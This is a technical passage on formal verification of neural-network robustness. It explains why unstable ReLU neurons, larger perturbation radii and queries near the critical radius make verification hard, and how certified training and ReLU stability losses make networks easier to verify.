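Trained networks depart from the model. The SDP-trained digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified has a single hidden layer, so the rule applies to all 500 of its neurons. At ε = 0.1, an average of 60% of them were unstable per image, well below the model's 97%. Training against perturbations probably keeps the weight sums small. The perturbation region is also smaller than the model assumes, because Tjeng and colleagues exclude brightness values below 0 or above 1, so black pixels, which make up most of a digit image, can only become brighter.

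In a convolutional layer, d is the number of input values the filter covers, which can be far fewer than the number in the whole image. The small convolutional digit networks in the same experiments use 4-by-4 filters, so d is 16 in their first layer. The model predicts that 25% of neurons with d = 16 are unstable at ε = 0.1.

### Later layers and saturation

The same model shows how ranges widen in later layers. Suppose each hidden layer has 100 neurons and the later weights have variance 2/100, which keeps the pre-activations at the centre on about the same scale. On average, a ReLU halves the width of a range. A second-layer neuron adds up 100 of these ranges, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. Interval arithmetic therefore gives it a range about 5.6 times as wide as a first-layer neuron's. For the digit image at ε = 0.01, the unstable share rises from 18% in the first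 layer to about 79% in the second and almost 100% in the third.

Much of this widening comes from the interval method. If no first-layer neuron changes phase, a second-layer pre-activation is a linear function of the input, and in this model its coefficients again have variance 1/d. Its true range is then about as wide as in the first layer. Linear bound propagation keeps track of these coefficients. Zhou and colleagues write the resulting lower bound as

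A·x₀ − ε(|A₁| + … + |A_d|) + c,

where A₁ to A_d are the coefficients of a linear function that lies below the pre-activation. The middle term has the same form as r in the first-layer rule. The constant c includes the relaxation errors of earlier unstable neurons, so a larger radius loosens the bound through both terms.

A larger box contains the smaller one, so a neuron that changes phase at one radius also does so at every larger radius. The number of such neurons can only grow until it includes every neuron in the network. Relaxation errors can keep growing after that. For an unstable neuron in the first layer, the gap between the ReLU and its upper line at z = 0 is

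h = (r² − z₀²)/(2r),

which approaches r/2 as the radius grows. The table applies this to the random first layer with 784 inputs. The average gap counts stable neurons as zero.

| ε | r | Unstable | Average gap h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 18% | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 74% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 2.23 | 97% | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 4.47 | almost 100% | 2.12 |

At small radii, the number of unstable neurons and the size of their gaps both grow in proportion to ε, so the average gap grows roughly with ε². Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the number of unstable neurons barely changes, but the average gap more than doubles.

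### Run time at different radii

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, verified the same digit classifiers at three radii. They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images for up to 120 seconds each. The table shows three of their networks, a small one with about 0.16 million parameters and two large ones with about 1.9 million. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, and "consistency" is their own method, which penalises differences in neuron behaviour between an image and a perturbed copy.

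| Network | ε | Unstable | Proved safe | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, TRADES | 0.1 | 28.0% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| | 0.2 | 65.2% | 89.5% | 13.7 |
| | 0.3 | 93.8% | 29.4% | 81.1 |
| Large, TRADES | 0.1 | 21.6% | 94.5% | 9.2 |
| | 0.2 | 82.8% | 2.3% | 111.8 |
| | 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 108.4 |
| Large, consistency | 0.1 | 7.9% | 96.6% | 4.0 |
| | 0.2 | 31.3% | 46.3% | 68.4 |
| | 0.3 | 47.5% | 0.0% | 107.7 |

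On the small network, increasing ε from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplied the unstable share by 2.3 and the mean time by 3.8. The next increase multiplied the unstable share by only 1.4 but the mean time by 5.9, even though the time limit cut off the slowest runs. This is consistent with errors continuing to grow after the number of unstable neurons levels off. However, the margin also shrinks as the region grows, which also makes a proof harder, and these measurements can't separate the two effects.

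More than half the neurons in the large network trained for consistency were still stable at ε = 0.3, but the verifier proved none of its queries safe. On the large TRADES network, the mean verification time fell slightly from ε = 0.2 to ε = 0.3, because a larger region makes some queries unsafe, and a single counterexample is enough to settle an unsafe query.

*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) reports a similar drop for a network that predicts voltages in a power grid. It describes a "robustness cliff" between ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.05 and concludes that the predictions become unreliable above about 0.02. But its results table divides queries into verified and unknown. Unless there are counterexamples, the drop could equally occur because the verifier's bounds become too loose to prove robustness.

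For some properties, ε doesn't determine the size of the input region. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies global robustness, which requires that any two inputs in a large region give similar outputs if they differ by at most ε. The region can be so large that most neurons are unstable, while ε limits only the difference between the two inputs. The paper's verifier therefore relaxes and splits the difference between a neuron's values on the two inputs, which worked better in the experiments than splitting the neuron itself.

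*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) varies the two factors separately. Its verifier, TwoSafe, considers only inputs that the network classifies with confidence at or above a chosen threshold. On ACAS networks with ε fixed at 0.001, verification took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and it timed out at 0.6. Part of this increase may come from the margin, since a lower threshold also admits inputs closer to a decision boundary. On the HAR benchmark, TwoSafe proved the property at every threshold from 0.6 upwards with ε = 0.001, but with ε = 0.01 it ran out of time or memory at thresholds of 0.8 and below.

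### Computing bounds over the right region

Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, point out that changing ε alters only the constraint that keeps the input inside the box in their mixed-integer formulation. If an encoding uses pre-activation bounds l and u, their best values change too. Bounds computed for a larger radius remain valid at a smaller one, so a solver can reuse them, but they may be looser than necessary. Bounds computed for a smaller radius may be wrong at a larger one.

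The experiment by Tjeng and colleagues mentioned earlier shows how much this looseness can matter. They computed bounds over all valid images, so each pixel could take any value from 0 to 1 instead of being limited to an interval at most 0.2 wide.

| | Bounds over the query's region | Bounds over all valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time for bounds (s) | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Mean solve time (s) | 0.08 | 56.47 |
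| Mean nodes | 1.91 | 650 |
| Median nodes | 0 | 65 |
| Timeouts | 0% | 0.47% |

Reusing the bounds required an initial computation of 3,593 seconds. After that, it saved about two seconds per image but added 56 seconds to the search. The median number of search nodes also rose from 0 to 65, so the looser bounds slowed typical queries as well as a few extreme ones.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

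A solver can shrink the region by cutting it along one input. According to Bunel and colleagues, this lets the solver easily recompute tighter bounds in every layer, including layers before any neuron it might have split. It also never creates an empty subproblem, which can happen when the solver fixes incompatible phases. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) adds that input splitting works with any activation function, including smooth ones that have no separate phases.

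Splitting one input's range achieves little when there are many inputs. Halving the range of input i shortens the range of a first-layer pre-activation, which has total width 2r, by ε|wᵢ|. If all weights have the same size, this is 1/(2d) of the width, or 10% with five inputs and 0.06% with 784. To halve the width, the solver must halve every input's range, which produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes for five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶, for a 784-pixel digit image. Splitting a neuron removes that neuron's relaxation error however many inputs there are.

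Solvers don't have to split every input, so it matters which ones they choose. A linear lower bound reaches its minimum at a corner of the input box, and after any split one half still contains that corner. The bound on that half improves only if the smaller box also tightens the relaxations. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) therefore argues that solvers should choose splits by their effect on the neurons whose relaxation is inexact, whereas many earlier methods ranked inputs by how strongly they influence the output. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that still chooses input splits by influence, but offers neuron splitting for problems with many inputs.

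On ACAS Xu, Bunel and colleagues got their best results with BaBSB, which splits inputs. But BaB, which always splits the input with the widest range, performed about as well as reluBaB, its neuron-splitting counterpart, so BaBSB's advantage came mainly from choosing good splits. Input splitting is practical with five inputs, but these results aren't strong evidence that it is better than neuron splitting in that setting.

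Input splitting performed poorly on digit images. To choose one split, BaBSB has to estimate bounds for both halves along each input, or 1,568 estimates for 784 pixels. It solved some of the queries that the mixed-integer solver MIPplanet could answer within 100 seconds, but did much worse than MIPplanet on them. BaBSR, which splits neurons, did better than MIPplanet there.

Splitting neurons was not enough by itself, however. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB all split neurons too, and none of them solved any of these easier queries in 100 seconds. BaBSR also had a good rule for choosing which neurons to split and spent less time on each node. Input splitting does not always work well with few inputs either. It did worst on the TwinStream networks, which have at most 25 inputs.

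Later solvers mostly follow the same division. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes neuron splitting as scaling better to images, because the number of input boxes can grow exponentially with the input dimension. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN splits inputs on ACAS Xu and control problems, and neurons on image classifiers.

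Input splitting has also become much faster. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN without clipping used 7.15 million subproblems to verify 138 queries in 281 seconds, or about 40 microseconds per subproblem, compared with 1.81 seconds for BaBSB. The hardware and bounding methods differ, so the comparison doesn't measure progress in splitting alone, but it shows why a solver can now process a very large number of small boxes.

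Even this speed isn't always enough when the region is large. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that neural networks keep a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) stable over wide ranges of physical states. On one such problem, α,β-CROWN without clipping reached the three-day limit before finishing. Complete clipping solved it in about 22 hours with 1.1 billion subproblems, and solved a version with a larger region in 29 hours with 1.5 billion.

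Tjeng and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of split. A solver could first split the input region wherever this would stabilise many neurons, then solve a mixed-integer program in each part.

### Inputs that affect the output

The number of inputs matters less if the output depends on only a few of them. An input whose weights are all zero adds nothing to r, and a solver never needs to split it. If only k inputs affect the output, halving the range of each gives 2ᵏ boxes, whatever the total number of inputs. Run times rose with the number of inputs on the PCAMNIST networks, but accuracy rose too, so at least some of the added inputs affected the output.

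In the family mentioned earlier, whose rival scores are sums of ReLUs, Troxell and colleagues can directly set the number of active inputs. The ReLUs have non-negative coefficients and the correct class has a constant score, so the margin is concave and its minimum over the box is at a corner. With ten active inputs, evaluating 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners is enough to prove the query safe, even if the network has hundreds of other inputs. Verifiers that don't use this property still have to relax and split the ReLUs.

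A perturbation rule can also limit how many inputs change. *FocusBranch* (2026) introduces a verifier for queries that allow any change to a fixed number of pixels. Each choice of pixels gives a region with few dimensions, but a 784-pixel image has about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. The verifier proved 99.8% of the candidate queries with three changeable pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five.

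Counting the inputs that matter can still overstate the difficulty, because an output may depend on many inputs only through one combination of them. The two-neuron example from the first section has this form. We can extend it to d inputs between −2 and 2, with sum s and output −|s|. If the property is that the output stays above −(2d + 1), the margin is again 1.

With interval arithmetic, a solver that splits inputs can close a box only if s keeps the same sign throughout it or the box's side lengths add up to less than 2d + 1. Either way, the box's volume is at most about 1.65 × 2ᵈ. The whole region has volume 4ᵈ, so the proof needs at least about 0.6 × 2ᵈ boxes. A single neuron split or the triangle relaxation still proves the property for any d, as in the original example.

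Troxell and colleagues' effective gradient dimension is about d for this network. It reflects how hard the network is to verify for a solver that splits along input axes, but not that the output varies in only one direction, which a solver can exploit by splitting on neurons.

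## Why queries near the critical radius are hardest

Enlarging the perturbation radius around a correctly classified image can turn a safe query into an unsafe one, but never the reverse, because the larger region contains the smaller one. The radius at which the answer changes is the critical radius, ε*, which depends on both the image and the network. The margin at radius ε, m(ε), never rises as ε grows, and it reaches zero at ε*.

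Before splitting, a solver usually computes a quick first relaxed bound, which can only prove safety, and runs a quick attack (a heuristic search for a counterexample), which can only disprove it. Both methods tend to fail near ε*.

### Three zones

The first bound is never above m(ε), so it reaches zero at a radius ε_L no larger than ε*. Below ε_L, this bound alone proves the query safe. An attack cannot succeed below ε*, and it usually succeeds reliably only above a somewhat larger radius, ε_A. Above ε_A, the solver finds a counterexample almost at once. Between ε_L and ε_A, the solver has to branch.

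The width of this middle zone depends on the methods used. In the two-neuron example from the first section, let each input range from −r to r. The smallest output is −2r, so the property y > −5 holds until r reaches 2.5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −4r and proves the property only below r = 1.25. The triangle relaxation gives exactly −2r, so it proves the property for every r below 2.5.

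Trained networks can have a wide middle zone. The best incomplete bound that Tjeng and colleagues tested on small digit classifiers covered less than half the true distance to a counterexample, so if a network were robust up to a radius of 0.1, that bound would verify it only below 0.05. They measured the distance to one chosen wrong class, whereas ε* is the smallest distance over all wrong classes. Newer bounds that tune the slopes of the relaxation are tighter, so the zone should be narrower for current solvers.

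Their results on the four small convolutional digit classifiers with certified training, listed earlier, show how many images fall into each zone. Training targeted a different radius for each network. The first bound in the table is the one that training minimised. Because the complete solver answered every query, the table also divides the middle zone into safe and unsafe queries.

| ε | Proved safe by the first bound | Counterexample found by attack | Middle zone, safe | Middle zone, unsafe |
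|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 65.0% | 22.7% | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.4 | 37.5% | 39.2% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

The attack column includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. The middle zone grows from under 2% to 23% of the images, but each row is a different network, so the table doesn't show how the zone changes for a single network as ε increases.

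The complete solver was slow on few of these middle-zone queries, and its mean time per image stayed below eight seconds on all four networks. It computes tighter bounds by linear programming, and at ε = 0.1 it finished more than 95% of the images without search. A query can therefore be in the middle zone for one bounding method and below it for another.

### The safe side: errors have to fall below the margin

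The subproblem that contains the worst input has a true minimum of m(ε), so branch and bound can close that subproblem only when the relaxation error there is smaller than m(ε). When ε is far below the critical radius ε*, a large error is acceptable. As ε rises toward ε*, m(ε) shrinks to zero, while the relaxation errors grow because a larger radius widens the neurons' ranges.

The margin matters only relative to these errors. Multiplying a network's output weights by 100 multiplies both the margin and the errors by 100 and leaves the query equally hard, so the raw margin is a poor way to compare different networks. The ratio ε/ε* doesn't have this problem, but calculating it requires finding ε*, which means solving the hard queries first.

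How quickly the work grows as the margin shrinks depends on what the solver splits. Suppose two identical neurons each compute ReLU(s), where s is the sum of d inputs, and the network outputs their difference plus a constant margin m. As in TwinStream, the output is always m. On an input box with side length w where both neurons are active, interval arithmetic bounds the difference between their outputs only to within dw, so it can close the box only if w is below m/d. Dividing m by ten therefore multiplies the number of boxes by about 10^d, or 100,000 for five inputs.

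A solver that splits on the phase instead, and keeps both outputs as functions of s, needs only two subproblems however small m is. More generally, such solvers need at most 2^U leaves at any margin, so the peak at ε* is finite, at least in exact arithmetic, and can be low if few neurons are unstable.

Bunel and colleagues varied the radius to create queries of graded difficulty. They chose seven radii between 0.11 and 0.14 for the smaller of their two convolutional digit classifiers, and seven between 0.14 and 0.175 for the larger one, which is more robust. They note that earlier convolutional benchmarks fixed the radius, so difficulty depended mainly on network size. In their PCAMNIST sweep, described earlier, run times were longest at margins near zero.

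Troxell and colleagues used networks with polynomial activations. They placed each input 0.02 from a known point on the decision boundary, then enlarged the region towards that point in controlled steps. They ran α,β-CROWN on five queries per radius with a limit of 300 seconds.

| ε | Remaining distance to the known point | Proved safe | Mean time (s) | Mean time of proved queries (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
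| 0.0150 | 0.0050 | 5 of 5 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.0190 | 0.0010 | 4 of 5 | 66.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 249.0 | 7.9 |

The mean time rises only because more queries time out. The queries that α,β-CROWN could still prove took no longer than before, which suggests that queries change suddenly from easy to unsolved instead of gradually taking longer. However, this evidence comes from only fifteen queries, on networks that have no ReLU phases to split.

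For ReLU networks, Troxell and colleagues computed ε* itself. For each wrong class, they used a mixed-integer program to find the size of the smallest perturbation that makes that class's score equal the correct class's score. The smallest of these sizes is ε*. They then set the radius at values ranging from 0.5 to at least 0.9999 times ε* on the small networks mentioned earlier.

Of the resulting 31 safe queries, NeuralSAT proved 27, nnenum 24, and α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT 19 each. α,β-CROWN took 242 seconds on average. If its 12 unproved queries all ran to the 600-second limit, the other 19 averaged about 17 seconds, so here too most queries seem to be either solved quickly or not solved at all. But these totals combine all multiples and network sizes, so they don't show how many failures were due to the radius.

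### The unsafe side: counterexamples are hard to find

Just above ε*, counterexamples exist but may occupy a tiny part of the region. In the two-neuron example, they lie in two corners that make up 0.15% of the region at r = 2.6 and 2.8% at r = 3. Random sampling would often miss them. A gradient-based attack would still succeed from almost any starting point, because reducing the margin always leads to one of those corners. In trained networks, such an attack can get stuck in other places where the margin is low but still positive.

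Tjeng and colleagues tested this with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. PGD starts from a random input in the region and repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the margin, returning to the region whenever a step leaves it. They ran PGD once per image on the four networks in the first table and grouped the images by their exact distance to the nearest counterexample. PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε.

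The first table shows roughly how often this matters. Among correctly classified images that had a counterexample, the attack failed to find one for 11% at ε = 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could be trained to have most of its counterexamples just inside the radius, which would make it look robust under attack when it isn't.

If the attack fails, branch and bound can still find a counterexample. Bunel and colleagues' solvers take the subproblem with the lowest bound first and evaluate the real network at randomly sampled inputs or at the input where the relaxed output is lowest. Because one counterexample ends the search, run times should depend more on luck just above ε* than just below it.

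### Searching for the critical radius

Binary search is the usual way to find the critical radius ε*. Each step tests the midpoint of an interval of radii and keeps the half that must contain ε*, so the queries soon cluster around ε*. Bunel and colleagues' 500 collision-prediction queries come from such a search, and some are extremely close to ε*. The network is so small that most solvers still answered them quickly, so closeness to ε* alone does not make a query slow.

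In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues ran the search on many images and networks. For the simplest networks, they tested two radii at once. They cancelled the query at the smaller radius if the larger proved safe, and the query at the larger radius if the smaller had a counterexample. They covered 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 and allowed one hour per query.

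When the verifier leaves some queries unanswered, the search gives only an interval, from the largest radius proved safe to the smallest with a known counterexample. This happened for 61 of 2,301 image-network pairs on twelve conventionally trained, fully connected digit classifiers, and far more often on other networks. The table shows averages over test images, and "adversarial" means training on images perturbed by PGD.

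| Network | Training | Largest radius proved safe | Gap to the smallest radius with a counterexample | Images with unanswered queries in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | standard | 0.031 | 0.002 | 5% |
| | adversarial | 0.268 | 0.003 | 35% |
| Digits, convolutional | standard | 0.138 | 0.012 | 76% |
| | adversarial | 0.159 | 0.037 | 98% |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | standard | 0.007 | 0.010 | 63% |
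| | adversarial | 0.015 | 0.029 | 85% |

Neighbouring radii were 0.002 apart for digits and about 0.004 for traffic signs, so the gap cannot be smaller than that spacing. On the adversarially trained traffic-sign network, even with an hour per query, the gap is about twice as wide as the range the verifier could prove safe.

Bosman and colleagues attribute the unanswered queries to the difficulty of verifying near the transition between safe and unsafe radii. Their run times support this for the fully connected traffic-sign networks, where every failure was a timeout. Across two architectures, each trained in three ways, 3,648 queries timed out and used about 98% of the total time. The other 5,600 or so took about a minute each on average. Hard queries are overrepresented in these figures because a binary search converges on the transition and may test several radii there that the verifier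 cannot decide.

For the convolutional traffic-sign networks, the gap reflects hardware or software limits rather than long searches. Between 85% and 100% of their images had unanswered queries in the gap, but none of the queries timed out. The unanswered ones failed with errors, such as running out of memory.

### Where numerical error decides the answer

Close to ε*, the margin is roughly G(ε* − ε), where G is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries at the worst input. If ε* is 0.05 and G is 10, the margin is 0.0005 at 0.999 times ε* and 0.00005 at 0.9999 times ε*. Optimisation solvers commonly accept constraint violations of around 10⁻⁶, and later layers can amplify them. As ε approaches ε*, the numerical error eventually becomes as large as the margin.

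Troxell and colleagues found that several verifiers reported counterexamples at 0.999 times the exact radius, where none exist. Across all 225 provably safe queries, Marabou gave five such false answers, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT gave none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerance. The solver that computed the exact radius also uses floating-point arithmetic, so for queries closest to that radius, the answer taken as correct depends on the solver's precision.

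Bunel and colleagues saw the same problem on the collision-prediction queries. When they passed the ReLU constraints directly to Gurobi, without first computing bounds, it returned several incorrect counterexamples. They counted a query as solved only if the returned input really violated the property. Running the network on that input is an easy check that catches most false counterexamples.

A false report of safety cannot be checked as simply. Troxell and colleagues discovered such a report when they tested radii above ε*. A widely used verifier examined several ways of violating the property in turn, but returned only the result of the last. If an earlier violation was possible and the last was not, it declared the query safe. The developers have since fixed this bug.

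Such errors also affect comparisons between solvers. According to Troxell and colleagues, the annual competition uses a majority vote when verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerance. Near ε*, the majority could be wrong if its verifiers use the same tolerance.

### The comparison with random satisfiability

Random satisfiability problems have a similar peak in difficulty. In random 3-SAT, each clause has three randomly chosen true-or-false variables, each negated with probability one half, and requires at least one of the three results to be true. With few clauses per variable, almost every formula has many solutions, and a solver soon finds one. With many clauses per variable, the solver runs into contradictions early in its search. At around 4.27 clauses per variable, about half of large formulas have a solution, and typical solving times are longest.

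Difficulty peaks in both SAT and verification where solutions or counterexamples are too rare to find quickly and proving that none exist takes a long search. Adding clauses removes solutions, whereas enlarging ε can only add counterexamples, so the two problems pass through their peaks in opposite directions.

But ε* is a threshold for one image and one network. Its counterpart in satisfiability is the point at which a particular formula, growing clause by clause, becomes unsatisfiable. Every formula that eventually becomes unsatisfiable has such a point, but random 3-SAT is special because nearly all large formulas reach it at almost the same ratio of clauses to variables.

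Critical radii vary widely from image to image. On one of the twelve digit classifiers that Bosman and colleagues tested, they averaged 0.072 with a standard deviation of 0.038. For eleven of the classifiers, the distribution was consistent with a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of large values. At a radius of 0.04, one network was robust on 66% of its correctly classified training images and another on 49%. A benchmark with a fixed radius therefore mixes images whose critical radii are well below, near and well above that radius.

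The same image can also be in different zones for different networks. The rank correlation of critical radii between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. An image's position relative to ε* is unknown before verification, unlike the ratio of clauses to variables, which anyone can compute from a formula.

For random satisfiability, researchers have measured run times across the whole peak. Nobody appears to have done this for neural networks. It would require timing the same images at fixed multiples of each image's ε*, both below and above ε*. The PCAMNIST sweep covers both sides, but it does so by shifting the output of a single network. Troxell and colleagues' exact-radius benchmark covers only the safe side. Bosman and colleagues ran 107,495 queries on training images for the twelve digit classifiers, but they report run times by network and search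 method, not by distance from ε*. Their data might be enough to draw the curve for these small networks, although its highest part would be missing because of timeouts.

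## Why certifiably trained networks are easier to verify

How hard a query is depends on the network's weights, and therefore on how the network was trained. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions on the training images, so it does nothing to stop neurons from changing phase near those images or to keep a solver's bounds tight. Other training methods do, and the difference in difficulty can be large, as it was between the two digit classifiers with the same architecture that Tjeng and colleagues compared.

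Suppose a safe query has margin m and the solver's first lower bound on it is L. Write E for the error, so that

L = m − E.

The solver has to search only if E is at least as large as m. Training can help by raising m, by stabilising neurons so that they no longer contribute to E, or by narrowing the ranges of the neurons that stay unstable. The main methods differ in which of these they target.

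| Training method | What it penalises | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | the loss at a perturbed input found by an attack | larger margin |
| Certified training | an upper bound on the loss over the whole region | margin and error together |
| ReLU stability loss | neurons whose bounds have opposite signs | fewer unstable neurons |
| Neuron behaviour consistency | changes in pre-activations between an image and a perturbed copy | fewer unstable neurons |
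| ℓ1 regularisation | the sum of the absolute weights | narrower ranges, sparser weights |

### Training on a provable bound

Adversarial training can raise m, but it puts no limit on E. Certified training works on L itself. For each training image and each wrong class i, it computes a lower bound Lᵢ on the correct class's score minus the score of class i, valid over the whole region. It then minimises

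log(1 + Σ exp(−Lᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. This is the usual classification loss with every score difference replaced by its lower bound, so it is never below the true worst-case loss. Training can reduce it by raising the margin or by reducing the error, and that error is what a solver would otherwise have to remove by splitting.

Most methods compute Lᵢ by interval arithmetic, called interval bound propagation (IBP) in this setting. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent leading methods. Larger absolute weights widen the intervals, so training can narrow them by shrinking the weights. It can also narrow them by making neurons inactive. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation range has width 2, its output range has width 2 when the centre is 1.2 (active), width 1 when the centre is 0 (unstable)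 and width 0 when the centre is −1.2 (inactive). Inactive neurons therefore tighten every later bound, and *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) notes that interval training systematically deactivates neurons.

It might seem better to train with tighter bounds. CROWN-IBP does so by using intervals for the hidden layers and linear bound propagation for the output. But tighter relaxations tend to give a less smooth loss, which is harder to minimise, and Mao and colleagues report that the loosest bounds, plain intervals, still train best. Recent methods keep the intervals and reduce their influence. SABR computes interval bounds only over a small box around an input found by an attack. MTL-IBP minimises

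(1 − τ) × (loss at an attacked input) + τ × (interval loss),

with τ as small as 0.01. These losses can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low value proves nothing, and the verifier has more left to do after training.

Mao and colleagues used each method to train the same seven-layer convolutional network, which has more than ten million parameters. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. When quicker bounds could not prove an image safe, they ran MN-BaB, the branch-and-bound solver of Ferrari and colleagues, for up to 1,000 seconds. For the share of unstable neurons, the table gives a lower estimate from sampled inputs and an upper limit from intervals.

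| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved by intervals | Proved by CROWN-IBP bounds | Proved by branch and bound | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7% | 72.4% | – | – | about 0% | – |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.3% | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% | 1.2–1.7% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 1.4–2.8% |
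| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 1.5–3.4% |

The adversarially trained network resists attack on the most images, so it probably has the most safe queries, but the verifier proved none of the ten it tried. This suggests that positive margins on many images are not enough to make a network easy to verify. Ten images is a small sample, however. A verifier that could prove a quarter of all images safe would still fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time. Smaller adversarially trained networks can also be much easier to verify, like the CIFAR-10 network on which β-CROWN verified 45.5% of the images.

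The MTL-IBP network has the most proofs of the certified networks, but the network trained with plain interval bounds (IBP) is easier to verify. On the IBP network, branch and bound raises the proved share by less than two percentage points. On the MTL-IBP network, intervals prove almost nothing and branch and bound proves 64.4%. Verifying the whole test set took about 270,000 seconds for MTL-IBP and 130,000 for IBP, or roughly 27 and 13 seconds per image. It left about 3.3% of the images undecided for MTL-IBP, compared with 0.1% for IBP. The MTL-IBP loss allows more error than the interval loss, but a solver can still remove it in most cases.

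Training also affects how well proofs can be reused across queries. Das and colleagues compared differently trained networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons. Shared proofs generally covered fewer queries on the standard and adversarially trained networks than on the certifiably trained ones, although results for the certifiably trained networks varied considerably between layers and datasets.

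### The ReLU stability loss

Instead of bounding the output, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, penalise unstable neurons directly. For every neuron with pre-activation bounds l and u, they add the term

−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the training loss, multiplied by a small weight. The product l·u is positive for a stable neuron and negative for an unstable one. The term is close to −1 for a clearly stable neuron, 0 for one with bounds (−1, 1), and 0.995 for one with bounds (−2, 2).

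The function is steepest where l·u = −1 and almost flat for much wider ranges. At (l, u) = (−2, 2), its slope with respect to l is about a fiftieth of the slope at (−1, 1). The loss can therefore push a neuron's range to one side of zero if it barely crosses zero, but it has little effect on a wide range until something else narrows it.

The bounds come from interval arithmetic. For smaller networks, the method tightens them by substituting the formulas of neurons that are certain to be active, so that terms can cancel. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the neurons x + 2 and 2 − x are both active and their sum is always 4, whereas plain intervals give a range of 3 to 5. On digits at ε = 0.1, training with the tighter bounds left 101 unstable neurons per image, while plain intervals left 158.

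Xiao and colleagues combined the loss with several simpler steps. The table shows the effect of adding one step at a time to an adversarially trained digit classifier at ε = 0.1. They used Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. The time limit was 120 seconds per image, except in the top row, which covers only 100 images with a limit of an hour. Setup time includes computing the bounds.

| Training steps so far | Clean accuracy | Unstable neurons | Setup (s) | Solve time (s) | Proved safe |
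|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 651 | 2,970 | 19.0% |
| + ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 505 | 79 | 22.0 | 82.2% |
| + removal of small weights | 98.99% | 503 | 19 | 11.7 | 89.1% |
| + removal of rarely needed ReLUs | 98.94% | 278 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 91.6% |
| + ReLU stability loss | 98.68% | 101 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 94.3% |

Most of the improvement came before the stability loss was added. Penalising the absolute weights alone removed two-thirds of the unstable neurons. This fits the rule that a first-layer neuron's range is proportional to the sum of its absolute weights. Adversarial training also encourages small weights, but evidently not strongly enough to remove these unstable neurons.

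The next step, setting weights below 0.001 to zero, barely changed the number of unstable neurons but nearly halved the solve time and cut the setup time by three-quarters, probably because the linear programs at each node were smaller and faster to solve. ReLU removal then replaces a neuron with zero if fewer than 10% of the training images activate it, and with a linear function if fewer than 10% leave it inactive.

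To isolate the effect of the stability loss, Xiao and colleagues changed only its weight. With a high weight, the network had 16% as many unstable neurons as without the loss, and verification was 65 times faster, but clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. With weights chosen to keep the drop in accuracy below half a point, verification was 4 to 13 times faster on digits and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. Some queries remained slow despite having few unstable neurons, and Xiao and colleagues do not establish which other properties of a network explain this.

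### Eighteen ways of stabilising neurons

These results come from one verifier, so they might not hold for others. *Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder et al., 2024) tested 18 training variants with three verifiers: α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum. The variants combine three ways of stabilising neurons with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable.

The three methods are the ReLU stability loss, bias shaping and stable pruning. Bias shaping changes a neuron's constant term just enough to move its estimated range to one side of zero. Stable pruning removes neurons whose upper bound is only slightly above zero, and the remaining weights adapt as training continues. Ways to estimate these ranges and bounds go from observing the neurons on training images to linear bound propagation with tuned slopes.

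Xu and colleagues used two fully connected digit classifiers, one with two layers of 256 neurons and one with six, and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. They trained each variant five times and gave the verifiers 50 robustness queries per network, each with a 300-second limit.

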